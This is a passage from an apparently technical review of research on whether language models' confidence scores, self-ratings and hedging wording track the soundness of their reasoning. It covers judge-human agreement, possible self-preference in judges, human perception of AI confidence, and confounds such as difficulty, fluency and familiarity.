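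That calculation has no unsound steps for a rater to flag, so its low score reflects clarity and economy rather than soundness. Similarly, in another trace, a model first gets a wrong common factor, 4, then corrects it to 12 and checks the result several times. The final answer is right, and some readers would count the correction in the trace's favour, but it gets 2 on every criterion. When confidence disagrees with an overall rating like this one, the disagreement may be about style as much as logic.

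Ten people rated 500 of the traces on the same criteria without seeing GPT-4o-mini's scores. Their ratings were within one point of the model's 78% of the time, and the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation is more convincing, because two raters choosing at random on a five-point scale would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. The correlation is also well above what judge models reached in the human rights study, perhaps because the traces here varied much more in quality. Only one person read each trace, so we don't know how well people would have agreed with one another.

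This human check tests the judge, not the confidence scores. The researchers could have correlated each model's confidence directly with the human ratings, which would have been the closest test yet of this section's question.

*Filtered Reasoning Score* also reports that its measure predicts when choosing by confidence will improve the reasoning, with a correlation of 0.49 across 54 combinations of model and dataset. The improvement is

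gain = quality of the most confident trace − quality of a random trace

But the measure is the average quality of the most confident traces, so the two things being compared are largely the same. Some correlation would be likely even if the measure had no predictive value. The ranking also pools traces from different questions, and about a third of the questions contributed no trace to the top tenth. Where the most confident traces are better, this may be partly because they answer easier questions.

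### Judging reasoning without an expert's solution

A model that rates its own reasoning normally has no expert solution to compare it with. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows how much difference an expert solution makes. Medical experts wrote step-by-step reasoning for 500 difficult questions and rated twelve models' explanations. Judge models rated the same explanations, with or without the experts' reasoning as a reference.

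| | Average ratings of the twelve models | Correlation with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 0.45–0.76 | |
| Judge with reference | 0.48–0.77 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Judge without reference | 0.82–0.91 | 0.01–0.27 |

Without a reference, the judge rated even the weakest model higher than the experts rated the strongest. It also gave the models similar scores, although the experts found large differences between them. The judge apparently scored plausible medical explanations as if they were good ones.

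With a reference, the judge's task is closer to comparing two texts. One question concerns a hospital patient who develops pneumonia a week after a stroke. The expert's reasoning has three parts: the test results suggest a bacterial infection, the timing suggests that he caught it in hospital, and the most common cause in such cases is *Staphylococcus aureus*. Llama-3.3-70B covered the first two but chose a different bacterium, and scored 2/3. A judge can notice the missing part without knowing any medicine. But such a score can mislead, because here the missing part decides the answer.

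The weak correlations without a reference are the better guide to self-ratings, though they don't measure self-ratings directly. They come from a judge rating explanations written mostly by other models, in a field where fluent errors are hard to spot. A model might do better in mathematics, where it can recalculate each step. But in medicine, a high self-rating with no outside check should carry little weight until someone shows that such ratings agree with those of experts.

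Reasoning text can also be informative without anyone asking for a rating. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues had GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro label teachers' actions, such as restating a pupil's words or pressing for an explanation, in transcripts of mathematics lessons and give a short reason for each label. Trained educators had already coded the transcripts, with agreement (kappa) above 0.90.

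The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict whether the label matched the human coding, using only the words of the reason. The best classifier was 81% accurate on lessons not used in training. Its published precision and recall imply that about 54% of the labels were correct and that it identified about three quarters of the wrong ones. Its kappa would be about 0.62, much better than chance.

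However, nobody rated the reasons. The human judgement concerns the label, and the assessor is a classifier trained on thousands of examples, not the model that wrote the reason. The reasons are also short justifications for a label rather than the reasoning that led to it, and Ahtisham and colleagues do not claim that they are faithful to that reasoning.

The classifier may have learned which labels tend to be wrong as well as what poor reasoning looks like. A reason containing "verbatim" was almost certainly given for the restating label, and the models may have been more reliable on that label. The results for separate labels suggest this too. On one rare and difficult label, getting pupils to respond to each other's ideas, the general classifier's F1 was 0.15. A classifier trained on that label alone reached 0.46, so the wording does help, but much less than the overall figure suggests.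 Reasons for incorrect labels also contained more hedging, although in the paper's example the word "might" is part of the pupil's idea, not the model's judgement of it.

### Do models favour their own reasoning?

A self-rating could also be too high because a model prefers reasoning that resembles its own. It isn't enough to show that a model rates its own traces above other models' traces, because they may really be better. Human ratings can correct for this:

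self-preference = (model's rating of its own traces − human rating of them) − (model's rating of other traces − human rating of them)

Suppose a model gives its own traces an average of 4.6 out of 5 and other models' traces 4.0, while people give them 4.3 and 3.9. The model rates its own traces 0.6 points higher than the others, but people also rate them 0.4 points higher, so that much of the gap comes from a real difference in quality. The remaining 0.2 points are self-preference.

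None of the studies above makes this comparison, and their indirect evidence is mixed. In the medical study, Zhou and colleagues had ten language models rate Llama-3.3-70B's explanations against the experts' reasoning. Seven judges gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55. The other three, all Llama models, gave averages between 0.70 and 0.89. They may have favoured a model from their own family, but they were also by far the smallest judges, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and may have been generous because they were weak. A small judge from another developer would have helped to separate these two possible causes.

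In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, 82% of GPT-4o-mini's ratings were within a point of GPT-4o's, compared with 78% for human ratings and 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Models from the same developer may judge reasoning by similar standards, which would make their agreement with each other a poor substitute for agreement with people. But none of the nine models being rated came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so these figures can't show whether a judge gives higher ratings to models from its own developer.

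The human rights study contains a small counterexample. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the conciseness of GPT-5.4's answers more leniently than GPT-5.5 did, even though GPT-5.5 is from the same family as GPT-5.4.

The experiment by Mei and colleagues doesn't show whether self-preference also explains Claude's growing confidence in its own traces. The prompt attributed each trace to "a model" or "the first model" and did not say that Claude had written it. Claude's confidence might have grown just as much with a trace from o3-mini. Swapping the traces between the models would have shown whether the author made any difference.

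## Do a model's expressions of doubt reflect its internal confidence, and how do people read them?

People who read a model's reasoning rarely see a confidence score and have to judge how sure the model is from its wording, so it matters whether a model that writes "probably" is actually less confident than one that doesn't. Gani and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this on reasoning traces. They used seven models and five datasets: olympiad mathematics (AIME), graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA), expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE), legal reasoning (LegalBench) and short stories that call for deduction (MuSR). They tested only two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, on all five.

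For each step, they compare D, the decisiveness of the language, with C, the model's internal confidence. Both run from 0 to 1:

F = 1 − |D − C|

F is 1 when the two match and falls as the difference between them grows, whichever is larger. Gani and colleagues call this faithfulness, but it concerns only expressed confidence, not whether the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer.

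A hedge that warns the reader about a wrong step can lower F, because F compares the wording with the model's confidence and not with the truth. Two steps of the notebook trace, with invented values of D, illustrate this. Step 3, "12 + 10 = 22", has no hedge, so D is 1.0, and its token-probability confidence was 0.97, which gives an F of 0.97. Step 4 is flawed, and its token-probability confidence was 0.90. If the model had hedged it by writing that the discount is "probably" 10% of 12, with a D of 0.7, F would be 0.80. Without the hedge, D would be 1.0 and F would be 0.90.

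The result reverses when sampling consistency is the measure of C. If the flawed step has a sampling consistency of 0.3, F is 0.60 with the hedge and 0.30 without it.

### Three estimates of internal confidence

Gani and colleagues estimate C in three ways: with their blended hidden-state score, with the sampling consistency of a step given the steps before it, and with token probabilities. Because resampling takes a lot of compute, they measure sampling consistency for at most 20 steps per trace.

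Their token-probability method differs from the geometric mean used for the notebook trace. At each position, it takes the model's five most likely next tokens and calculates

score of a position = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₅) / 5

The score is high when one token dominates and the alternatives are very unlikely. Gani and colleagues average it over the step, divide by 8 and cap the result, C, at 1. They chose 8 to suit the range of scores in early experiments, so C is not a probability. If the top token always has a probability of 0.996 and the next four have 0.001 each, C is 0.69. It falls to 0.20 if all five have a probability of 0.2. An unhedged statement from a nearly certain model could therefore have an F of only 0.69 because of the scaling.

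### What would an uninformative speaker score?

A plain average of F would flatter a model that is confident on most questions and always sounds sure. To avoid this, Gani and colleagues use a dataset-level score called cMFG*. They sort the traces by average confidence, divide them into groups of equal size, and average F within each group. They then weight each group by its width, meaning the range of confidence that it covers:

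cMFG* = Σ (width of group × average F in group) / Σ width of group

Every part of the model's confidence range then counts equally, however many traces fall there.

A model whose tone never changes doesn't help readers tell which traces to doubt, but it can still score well. The paper doesn't report a score for such a model, but it can be calculated from the formula. If D is always 1, then F = 1 − (1 − C) = C, and averaging F evenly over the confidence range gives the midpoint of that range. An always-decisive model would therefore score 0.5 if its confidence ran from 0 to 1, but 0.8 if it ran from 0.6 to 1.0. A constant but milder tone could score higher. With D fixed at 0.8 and confidence between 0.6 and 1.0, the average gap is 0.1 and the score is 0.9, assuming that confidence doesn't vary within a trace.

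The table gives averages over the five datasets, without any special prompt.

| Estimate of internal confidence | DeepSeek-R1-8B, mean confidence | DeepSeek-R1-8B, cMFG* | QwQ-32B, mean confidence | QwQ-32B, cMFG* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Token probabilities | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

Gani and colleagues describe scores in this range as moderate, but a model that always sounds certain could sometimes score higher. If confidence is spread evenly around its mean, that model's cMFG* would equal its mean confidence, which is higher than the actual score in three of the six cases: DeepSeek with sampling consistency, and QwQ with hidden states and with sampling consistency. This comparison is rough because the true baseline depends on the range of confidence, not its mean.

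The confidence estimates also differ for the same traces. QwQ is the more confident of the two models when measured by hidden states, but DeepSeek is when measured by token probabilities. In one LegalBench trace, QwQ's task is to decide whether a sentence about powers of attorney overrules an earlier decision. The trace expresses uncertainty, changes direction and correctly answers no. Its steps have an average decisiveness of 0.57. Their average confidence is 0.68 by token probabilities (F = 0.87), 0.73 by hidden states (F = 0.75) and 0.88 by sampling consistency (F = 0.62). Whether QwQ's internal state justified its caution depends on which of these estimates represents that state.

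In one MuSR story, a repeated mistake produced high sampling consistency. A character moves a logbook, and the question is where a colleague who doesn't know it was moved would look for it. QwQ wrongly gave the new location in a three-step trace, with a sampling consistency of 1.0. DeepSeek reached the right answer in 147 steps, with a sampling consistency of 0.54.

Rank correlations avoid the problem of scale because they measure only whether more decisive steps tend to be more confident. Gani and colleagues found a correlation between decisiveness and confidence of 0.45 for token probabilities, 0.21 for hidden states and 0.16 for sampling consistency. So the wording carries some information about internal confidence, though not much by the last two measures. Gani and colleagues suggest that token probabilities correlate best because they follow the surface form of the text, which decisiveness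 also measures.

### Sounding more cautious without being less confident

Training a model to reason at length can change its tone much more than its confidence. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version that other researchers had trained further on long traces from DeepSeek-R1. The retrained model's responses contained more hesitation, self-questioning and self-correction, and its decisiveness on SuperGPQA fell from 0.80 to 0.46. Its confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89 when measured from hidden states and from 0.74 to 0.79 when measured from token probabilities. The hidden-state cMFG* fell from 0.82 to 0.53.

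Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern, with decisiveness falling from 0.96 to 0.58. Its token-probability confidence also fell, from 0.91 to 0.82, so some of the added caution may have reflected lower internal confidence. The original version's high scores are a weak standard for comparison. On AIME, its hidden-state cMFG* was 0.91, but its average decisiveness was 0.97 and its average confidence was 0.94. A model that uses decisive language and has high confidence nearly all the time would get such a score without ever marking a doubtful step.

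Prompts that asked for honest hedging barely changed cMFG* on average, whichever of the three estimates of confidence was used. One prompt told models to express confidence based on their own perception. Another added a list of phrases with numbers attached, such as "almost certain" for 0.92 and "about even" for 0.51. Accuracy often improved, and DeepSeek-R1-8B's rose from 63% to 77% on AIME with the second prompt.

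These results all depend on decisiveness scores from the judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.884 with human ratings on 300 short factual answers, which contained hedging phrases that people had rated in a survey. But a high correlation was likely, because the judge's rated examples included several of the same phrases with almost exactly the survey's values. The correlation was 0.63 on 759 longer texts that people had rated for assertiveness. Neither set consisted of reasoning traces, but the lower figure is probably the better guide because a step in a trace can run to several sentences.

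Some of those examples also have odd scores. A sentence with "likely" gets 0.267 and one with "probably" gets 0.689, although people usually read the two words as close in meaning. "Not enough information" gets 1.0, and a question about changing one's view gets 0.011. If Gemini scores all questions this way, a step like "Does the discount apply to the total?" would count as extreme doubt, even though the model being scored may only be introducing its next calculation. This could explain part of the fall in decisiveness after reasoning training, since the retrained models' outputs contained more self-questioning.

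### Words that predict wrong answers

A trace can contain useful warnings of a wrong answer even when its tone doesn't match the model's confidence. In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) looked for words that predict a wrong final answer. They collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from early 2025, on 2,088 questions from HLE and 4,428 mathematics problems from Omni-MATH. For every word that appeared in at least 300 traces in each combination of model and dataset, they compared the accuracy of responses containing the word with the average accuracy.

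Responses whose traces contained "guess", "stuck", "hard", "probably" or "possibly" were wrong more often than average in all four combinations. No word reliably predicted a right answer. Only "so" was linked to higher accuracy in all four, which the researchers attributed to chance. The models' stated confidence, by contrast, was almost useless on HLE. DeepSeek-R1 got 8.6% of the questions right with a calibration error of 78%, and Claude got 9.2% right with a calibration error of 85%.

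Trace length may explain some of the link between words and errors. A longer trace is more likely to contain any given word, and longer traces on Omni-MATH were more often wrong. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by about 6% for every extra thousand words and Claude's by 3%. On HLE, length made no clear difference to accuracy, so it can't easily explain the results there.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also calculated a hedging rate, the share of sentences with at least one hedging expression, which depends less on length. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude on Omni-MATH, and −0.10 and −0.04 on HLE. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in whether answers were right. Their list of hedges includes words such as "would", "should" and "mainly", which often express no doubt, so a more careful list might predict accuracy better.

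The hedging rate is a better indicator of which dataset is hard than of which answer is wrong. The median rate was about 10% on Omni-MATH, where the models were right roughly 70% of the time, and about 20% on HLE. In the study by Gani and colleagues, QwQ-32B's decisiveness likewise dropped from 0.75 on AIME to 0.55 on HLE, while its accuracy fell from 87% to 11%. Neither study checked whether the models hedged on the flawed steps.

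The two studies are compatible because F doesn't measure how well decisiveness predicts errors. Suppose a model's internal confidence is 0.9 at every step, while its decisiveness is 0.6 at sound steps and 0.4 at flawed ones. F is only 0.7 at the sound steps and 0.5 at the flawed ones, but decisiveness separates the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If a second model's confidence and decisiveness are both 1.0 at every step, its F is perfect, but its decisiveness has an AUROC of 0.5, so its wording can't help someone checking a trace find errors.

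### What people infer from the wording

Hedges strongly affect how readers judge a model's answer, but an ordinary explanation does little to help them judge whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answers but not its confidence scores. The questions were either multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, or short trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini, all now old models. The researchers measured the model's own confidence using the token probability of the chosen letter on the exam questions and P(true) on the trivia.

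In the first experiment, 122 participants read the model's default explanations. The table shows how well the model's confidence and the participants' estimates each separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The model's figures are typical, since *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reports that most published values for factual questions fall between 0.70 and 0.85. The participants did only slightly better than guessing, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

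On the exam questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may have contributed. Steyvers and colleagues included many questions on which the model was unsure, to cover all levels of confidence, and accuracy was 50% to 63%. Someone used to a chatbot that handles everyday questions well could reasonably have expected higher accuracy.

The explanations also differ from the traces discussed so far because the model chose an answer first and explained it only when given a second prompt. Explanations written this way are unlikely to show where the model was uncertain while choosing.

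In the second experiment, 179 other participants read explanations in which the model had been told to say it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each step down in stated certainty clearly lowered their estimates. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But the extra text didn't help them pick out the right answers. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence, and the statistical test favoured no difference between them. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned the degree of certainty without regard to the model's confidence, which made it misleading as often as helpful.

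Steyvers and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the wording followed the model's confidence. They kept only the estimates from cases where the wording matched the confidence, for example where a participant read "I am not sure" and the model's confidence was low. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, because knowing the model is probably wrong doesn't tell a person which option is right. When participants in the exam experiments rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

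So hedges can help readers if they track the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues achieved this by first measuring the confidence and then choosing wording to match it. In the study by Gani and colleagues, reasoning models asked to do the matching themselves showed almost no improvement.

### Beliefs that readers bring with them

People also judge a machine's confidence by what they already believe about machines. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments with 52 to 113 participants each. In the first, participants watched another person and a robot choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated from 0 to 100 how confident the person or robot had seemed. The same statistical model of a real person's performance generated the choices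 and response times for both, so the two were equally accurate and equally fast overall.

Participants sensibly rated faster choices and correct ones as more confident, with averages of 55 for correct choices and 45 for errors. But they also rated the robot more confident than the person. The difference persisted when the researchers made the behaviour more machine-like, replaced the robot with a "computer algorithm" or switched to questions about which of two countries has more people.

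| Experiment | Artificial agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Images, robot with human-like behaviour | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| 2. Images, robot with machine-like behaviour | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| 3. Images, computer algorithm | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| 4. Country populations, computer algorithm | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| 6. Emotions in faces, computer algorithm | 69.9 | 70.3 |

The gap disappeared when the task was to name the emotion on a face, where people may not expect a computer to have an advantage. In the fifth experiment, participants made their own choice about the images and could change it after seeing advice. When the advice disagreed with their choice, they were more likely to switch if it came from the algorithm than if it came from a person. The published regression coefficient implies that the odds of switching were about four times as high with the algorithm's advice.

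Colombatto and Fleming's experiments used no chatbots, and the only text participants read from the agents was a line of advice, such as "left", in one experiment. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* nevertheless describes the participants as judging chatbots and presents the research as an explanation of why people trust "smooth-talking AI". The experiments measured how confident an agent seemed, not how accurate people thought it was. They therefore don't show how people read hedges in a trace, but they do show that two readers could see the same output and attribute different levels of confidence to it.

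The last experiment tested whether expectations about accuracy cause such differences. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both algorithms were then right 65% of the time, and participants rated each algorithm's confidence. The algorithm that had been more accurate earlier averaged 58.9 and the other 55.1. This difference is smaller than the gap between robot and person in the first two experiments, but it came from a single short session of watching. A model's reputation could similarly affect how confident its reasoning seems, even when the wording stays the same.

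## Could the two agree for reasons other than soundness?

Confidence scores can be low where people flag reasoning as flawed, even if the scores don't detect the flaws themselves. The scores and the human judgements could both depend on something that tends to accompany flaws, such as a hard problem, a late or long step, clumsy wording or an unusual method. Researchers can check these explanations by holding the suspected cause fixed and seeing whether the agreement remains.

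### Hard problems attract both flags and doubt

Suppose a dataset has 100 steps from easy problems and 100 from hard ones. Humans flag 2% of the easy steps, and the model scores 5% of them below some cut-off. For the hard steps, the figures are 40% and 60%. Within each group, flags and low scores are independent, so a low-scoring step is no more likely to be flagged than any other step in that group. The table gives the expected number of steps.

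| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans flag, model doubts | 0.1 | 24 | 24.1 |
| Humans flag, model doesn't doubt | 1.9 | 16 | 17.9 |
| Humans don't flag, model doubts | 4.9 | 36 | 40.9 |
| Neither | 93.1 | 24 | 117.1 |

Kappa is 0 within each group. For all 200 steps together, raw agreement is 141.2 / 200 = 0.706. Humans flag 21% of the steps and the model doubts 32.5%, so

pₑ = 0.21 × 0.325 + 0.79 × 0.675 = 0.6015

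κ = (0.706 − 0.6015) / (1 − 0.6015) = 0.26

The confidence score reaches a pooled AUROC of 0.66 by separating easy problems from hard ones, not by finding flawed steps within a problem. Someone who checked the steps with low confidence scores in a hard problem would find that humans had flagged 40% of them, the same share as among steps picked at random from that problem.

Some real confidence scores track problem difficulty. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty of a mathematics problem by the share of other models that got it wrong. They computed one confidence score by rewording the problem seven times and counting how often pairs of answers disagreed. Its rank correlation with difficulty was 0.53 on one dataset and 0.56 on another. The correlation was 0.51 on both datasets for variation among repeated samples, but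 only about 0.25 for average token entropy. Difficulty is therefore a more serious rival explanation for agreement with human judgements when scores are based on repeated attempts than when they are based on average token entropy.

The correlation was only slightly weaker among problems that the model got right, at 0.49 for rewording and 0.44 for repeated samples. For example, Qwen3-8B solved a problem about complex numbers that three quarters of the models failed. Across seven rewordings of the problem, it gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no usable answer twice. This inconsistency was a fair sign that the problem was hard, even though the model's original answer was correct.

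A predictor can do well from the question alone. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, kept a record of models' graded attempts. In one test, they predicted success on a new question from the past success rate on similar questions, without using the new answer. These predictions separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.73 over four models and six benchmarks, compared with about 0.75 for the confidence that the models stated after answering. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, the average AUROC was 0.77 for stated confidence and 0.67 for predictions from similar past tasks, so the models' confidence there probably contained information about the attempt itself.

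The simplest remedy is to calculate AUROC from pairs of steps within the same trace. A score that only tracks problem difficulty then gets 0.5. Traces without flags contribute no pairs, so a small dataset may leave too few for a useful estimate. Researchers can instead group problems of similar difficulty, shuffle the scores within each group and recompute the pooled measure. In the example, kappa stays at about 0.26 on average after shuffling, so difficulty alone accounts for it.

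Steps in one trace can also differ in difficulty, since long division is harder than copying a number from the question. A stricter test would give the model a sound and a flawed version of the same step, each after the same preceding text. This would hold difficulty and position fixed, and length too if the researchers keep the wording similar. But flaws that researchers insert may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

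### Late steps and long steps

Errors are more common at some steps of a trace than at others. In *MPBench* (2025), a test set that includes reasoning about images, they are most common at step 4 and become rarer towards both ends. Labelling rules can also lead to more of the later steps being marked wrong. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, also counts a later step as wrong if it uses an earlier error to advance the argument, but not if it only restates the current position.

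A confidence score might fall by 0.01 at each step, whatever the step contains. If an error enters at step 4 of ten and raters flag every step from there on, this score has an AUROC of 1 against their flags. If they flag only step 4, its AUROC is 0.33. Neither result shows whether the score detects errors.

Models that look for errors often do better when the error comes later. In *StepBench* (2026), which tests understanding of real-world procedures, Gemini 3 Flash found the incorrect step 65% of the time when it came first and 77% when it came last. For the much smaller Qwen3 4B, the figures were 27% and 60%. The procedures with the error first were different from those with the error last, so position may not be the cause.

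*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models tend to locate a misunderstanding of the question much later than it occurs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) suggests something similar for models that use software tools. Gemini 3 Flash Preview judged 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases, perhaps because later steps spoiled by an error are easier to recognise than the error itself. A confidence score with the same weakness would agree better with raters who also flag the later steps than with raters who stop at the first error.

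Step length can also make confidence scores and human ratings agree. A longer step contains more claims for a rater to object to, and more tokens that might have a low probability for harmless reasons. If each token has a 1% chance of this, a ten-token step has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such token, and a sixty-token step about 45%. Scores based on a step's least likely or most uncertain token therefore tend to fall as steps get longer.

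*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) proposes the length of a whole trace as a practical confidence measure. In the study by Bao and colleagues, trace length correlated with difficulty about as well as the rewording score did. A sensible baseline is therefore a model that predicts human flags from each step's position and length alone. If adding the confidence score doesn't improve those predictions on new traces, there is no evidence that the score detects flaws.

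### Fluent sentences in the wrong order

Fluent text is easy for a language model to predict and easy for a reader to accept, so clumsy steps with sound logic could get both low confidence scores and flags from human readers. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tried to separate fluency from logic by disrupting the links between steps while leaving the sentences intact. They sampled ten traces per question and picked the one with the highest confidence, using average token probability and two related scores. They then recomputed the confidence after each disruption and picked again. The table shows how often the chosen trace had the right answer, averaged over five datasets.

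| How the confidence was computed | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| On the original trace | 48.7% | 29.1% |
| On each step without the earlier ones | 49.4% | 28.7% |
| On each step without the earlier ones or the question | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| With the steps in random order | 48.4% | 29.0% |
| On the original trace, by a model with 0.5 billion parameters | 48.0% | 29.3% |

If the scores depended heavily on whether each step follows from the last, shuffling the steps should have made the choices worse. Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mostly reflect fluency and the model's prior expectations.

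But the confidence scores may not have been much use to begin with. A third model, Phi-3.5-mini, answered 24.9% of difficult science questions correctly when the trace was chosen by confidence, and 23.9% on average without selection. The paper reports that this model's accuracy drops by about 7 points when each step is scored alone, but the "original" figures in that comparison match Qwen's on four of the five datasets, which looks like a copying error. Compared with the baseline the paper gives for Phi elsewhere, scoring each step alone doesn't change its average accuracy.

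Kim and Kim also try to remove fluency from the score:

new score = confidence in context − 0.5 × confidence with each step read alone

This raised average accuracy only from 38.7% to 39.1%. Nobody rated the steps in these experiments, so the results show what affects the scores but not how much of the scores' agreement with human flags comes from fluency.

### Familiar words and familiar mistakes

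Certain words in a trace also go with higher or lower confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) had nine models answer questions from five multiple-choice datasets, and measured confidence as the probability of the answer option after the reasoning. They used one regression to find which phrases of one to five words predicted confidence, and another to find which predicted a right answer. The table gives some results for R1 Llama, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The researchers standardised the regression weights across phrases, so they show which phrases matter most but not how far each one moves the probability.

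| Word in the trace | Weight for confidence | Weight for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "wait" | 1.37 | none |
| "sure" | 1.00 | none |
| "hmm" | 0.92 | none |
| "mistake" | −1.06 | none |
| "perhaps" | −3.28 | −2.17 |

"Perhaps" predicted both low confidence and wrong answers, so the lower confidence had some justification. "Mistake" predicted low confidence but didn't help predict errors. A reader who also becomes suspicious at "mistake" might flag a nearby step, and the reader and the model would then agree even though the step has no flaw. "Wait" and "hmm" should reduce agreement, because readers probably take them as signs of doubt, while the model's confidence is higher when they appear.

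The cues also vary between models. The word "correct" was associated with higher confidence for Nemotron (1.09) and lower confidence for Phi-4 (−0.55). Some cues probably reflect the type of question. For Nemotron, "percentage" had a negative weight and "passage" a positive one, which suggests it was less confident on arithmetic than on reading comprehension. That would be another effect of difficulty or subject rather than wording.

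Ozaki and colleagues then had the models reason again while either suppressing or adding the phrases linked to overconfidence. They report lower calibration error for many models, with Nemotron's falling from 0.415 to 0.334, and conclude that the phrases affect confidence causally. But Llama 3.3's calibration error rose from 0.121 to 0.146, and its accuracy fell from 38% to 28%. Adding the overconfident phrases also improved calibration in several models, which is hard to reconcile with the causal claim. Perhaps any instruction about wording changes the reasoning enough to alter the model's confidence.

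A more basic kind of familiarity depends on who wrote the reasoning. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems and had language models write another 224 answers to the same problems in the role of students. Experts graded both sets, and four judge models then graded them with the same scoring guide.

| Judge | Exact match, model-written | Exact match, student | Off by 2+ points, model-written | Off by 2+ points, student |
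|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Every judge did worse on student work, but people applied the guide to it much more consistently. On 50 student answers, a second human grader matched the first grader's score exactly 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more.

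Mao and colleagues also measured how predictable the faulty passages were to Qwen3-8B. Just before each new step, the model gives every token a probability of coming next. Their measure is the highest probability, across all steps in a passage, given to a token that appears in the step that follows. It averaged 0.327 for model-written errors and 0.110 for student errors. A maximum tends to be higher for longer passages, which could distort the comparison. But the gap also appeared with Llama and InternLM models, and with perplexity, which averages over all the tokens in a step.

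Token-probability confidence therefore seems to partly measure familiarity. A typical model mistake gets a higher confidence score than a student's mistake. If a dataset mixes model and student work and the students make more errors, a score that only reflected who wrote the work would still agree with human flags, just as in the example of easy and hard problems. Good results on student errors also wouldn't show that the score can find errors in a model's own traces.

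The predictability figures cover only passages that lost points, so we can't tell from them whether sound student steps are more predictable than flawed ones. The researchers converted the students' handwriting to text and translated material into English, which could have made the text harder to predict and grade. Rewriting the student steps in a standard style didn't help, and the probe's average fell to 0.060.

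Unfamiliarity may not explain the poor grading either. In one case, Gemini correctly identified a student's algebra error but gave 11 points out of 14 where the expert gave 2. The difference was in marking policy, because Gemini gave credit for later work based on the error. A better test of familiarity would compare common mistakes with sound but unusual methods by the same kind of writer. If the mistakes score higher, the score is measuring familiarity.

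### When a model supplies the flags

In many comparisons, such as Liu and colleagues' main tests with GPT-4o's labels, a model replaces the human rater, so part of the agreement may be between models. Suppose 20 of 100 steps are flawed. A labelling model and a low confidence score each flag 12 of the flawed steps and miss 8, with no false alarms. Each then has a kappa of 0.71 with the truth. Their kappa with each other is 1 if they miss the same 8 flaws, but about 0.55 if their misses are independent. Model labels can therefore make a confidence score look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the two miss the same flaws.

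Blind spots matter most when a model supplies its own labels. Zhang and colleagues replaced the true grades in their record of past attempts with labels based on the model's own majority answers, so the record listed confident failures as successes. On questions where the majority was wrong, this made confidence 0.13 to 0.25 higher than it was with true grades. Labels from a separate judge that never saw the answer key matched the true grades 91% of the time and worked almost as well as they did. The researchers could see the damage only because they still tested the results against true grades.

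In *RealMath-Eval*, judges graded model-written answers more accurately than student ones. This is some evidence that judges don't generally overlook the kinds of mistakes that models make, because the opposite result would be more likely if they did. But the model-written answers came mostly from small or older models, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a strong judge notices the mistakes it would make itself. It also doesn't rule out self-preference.

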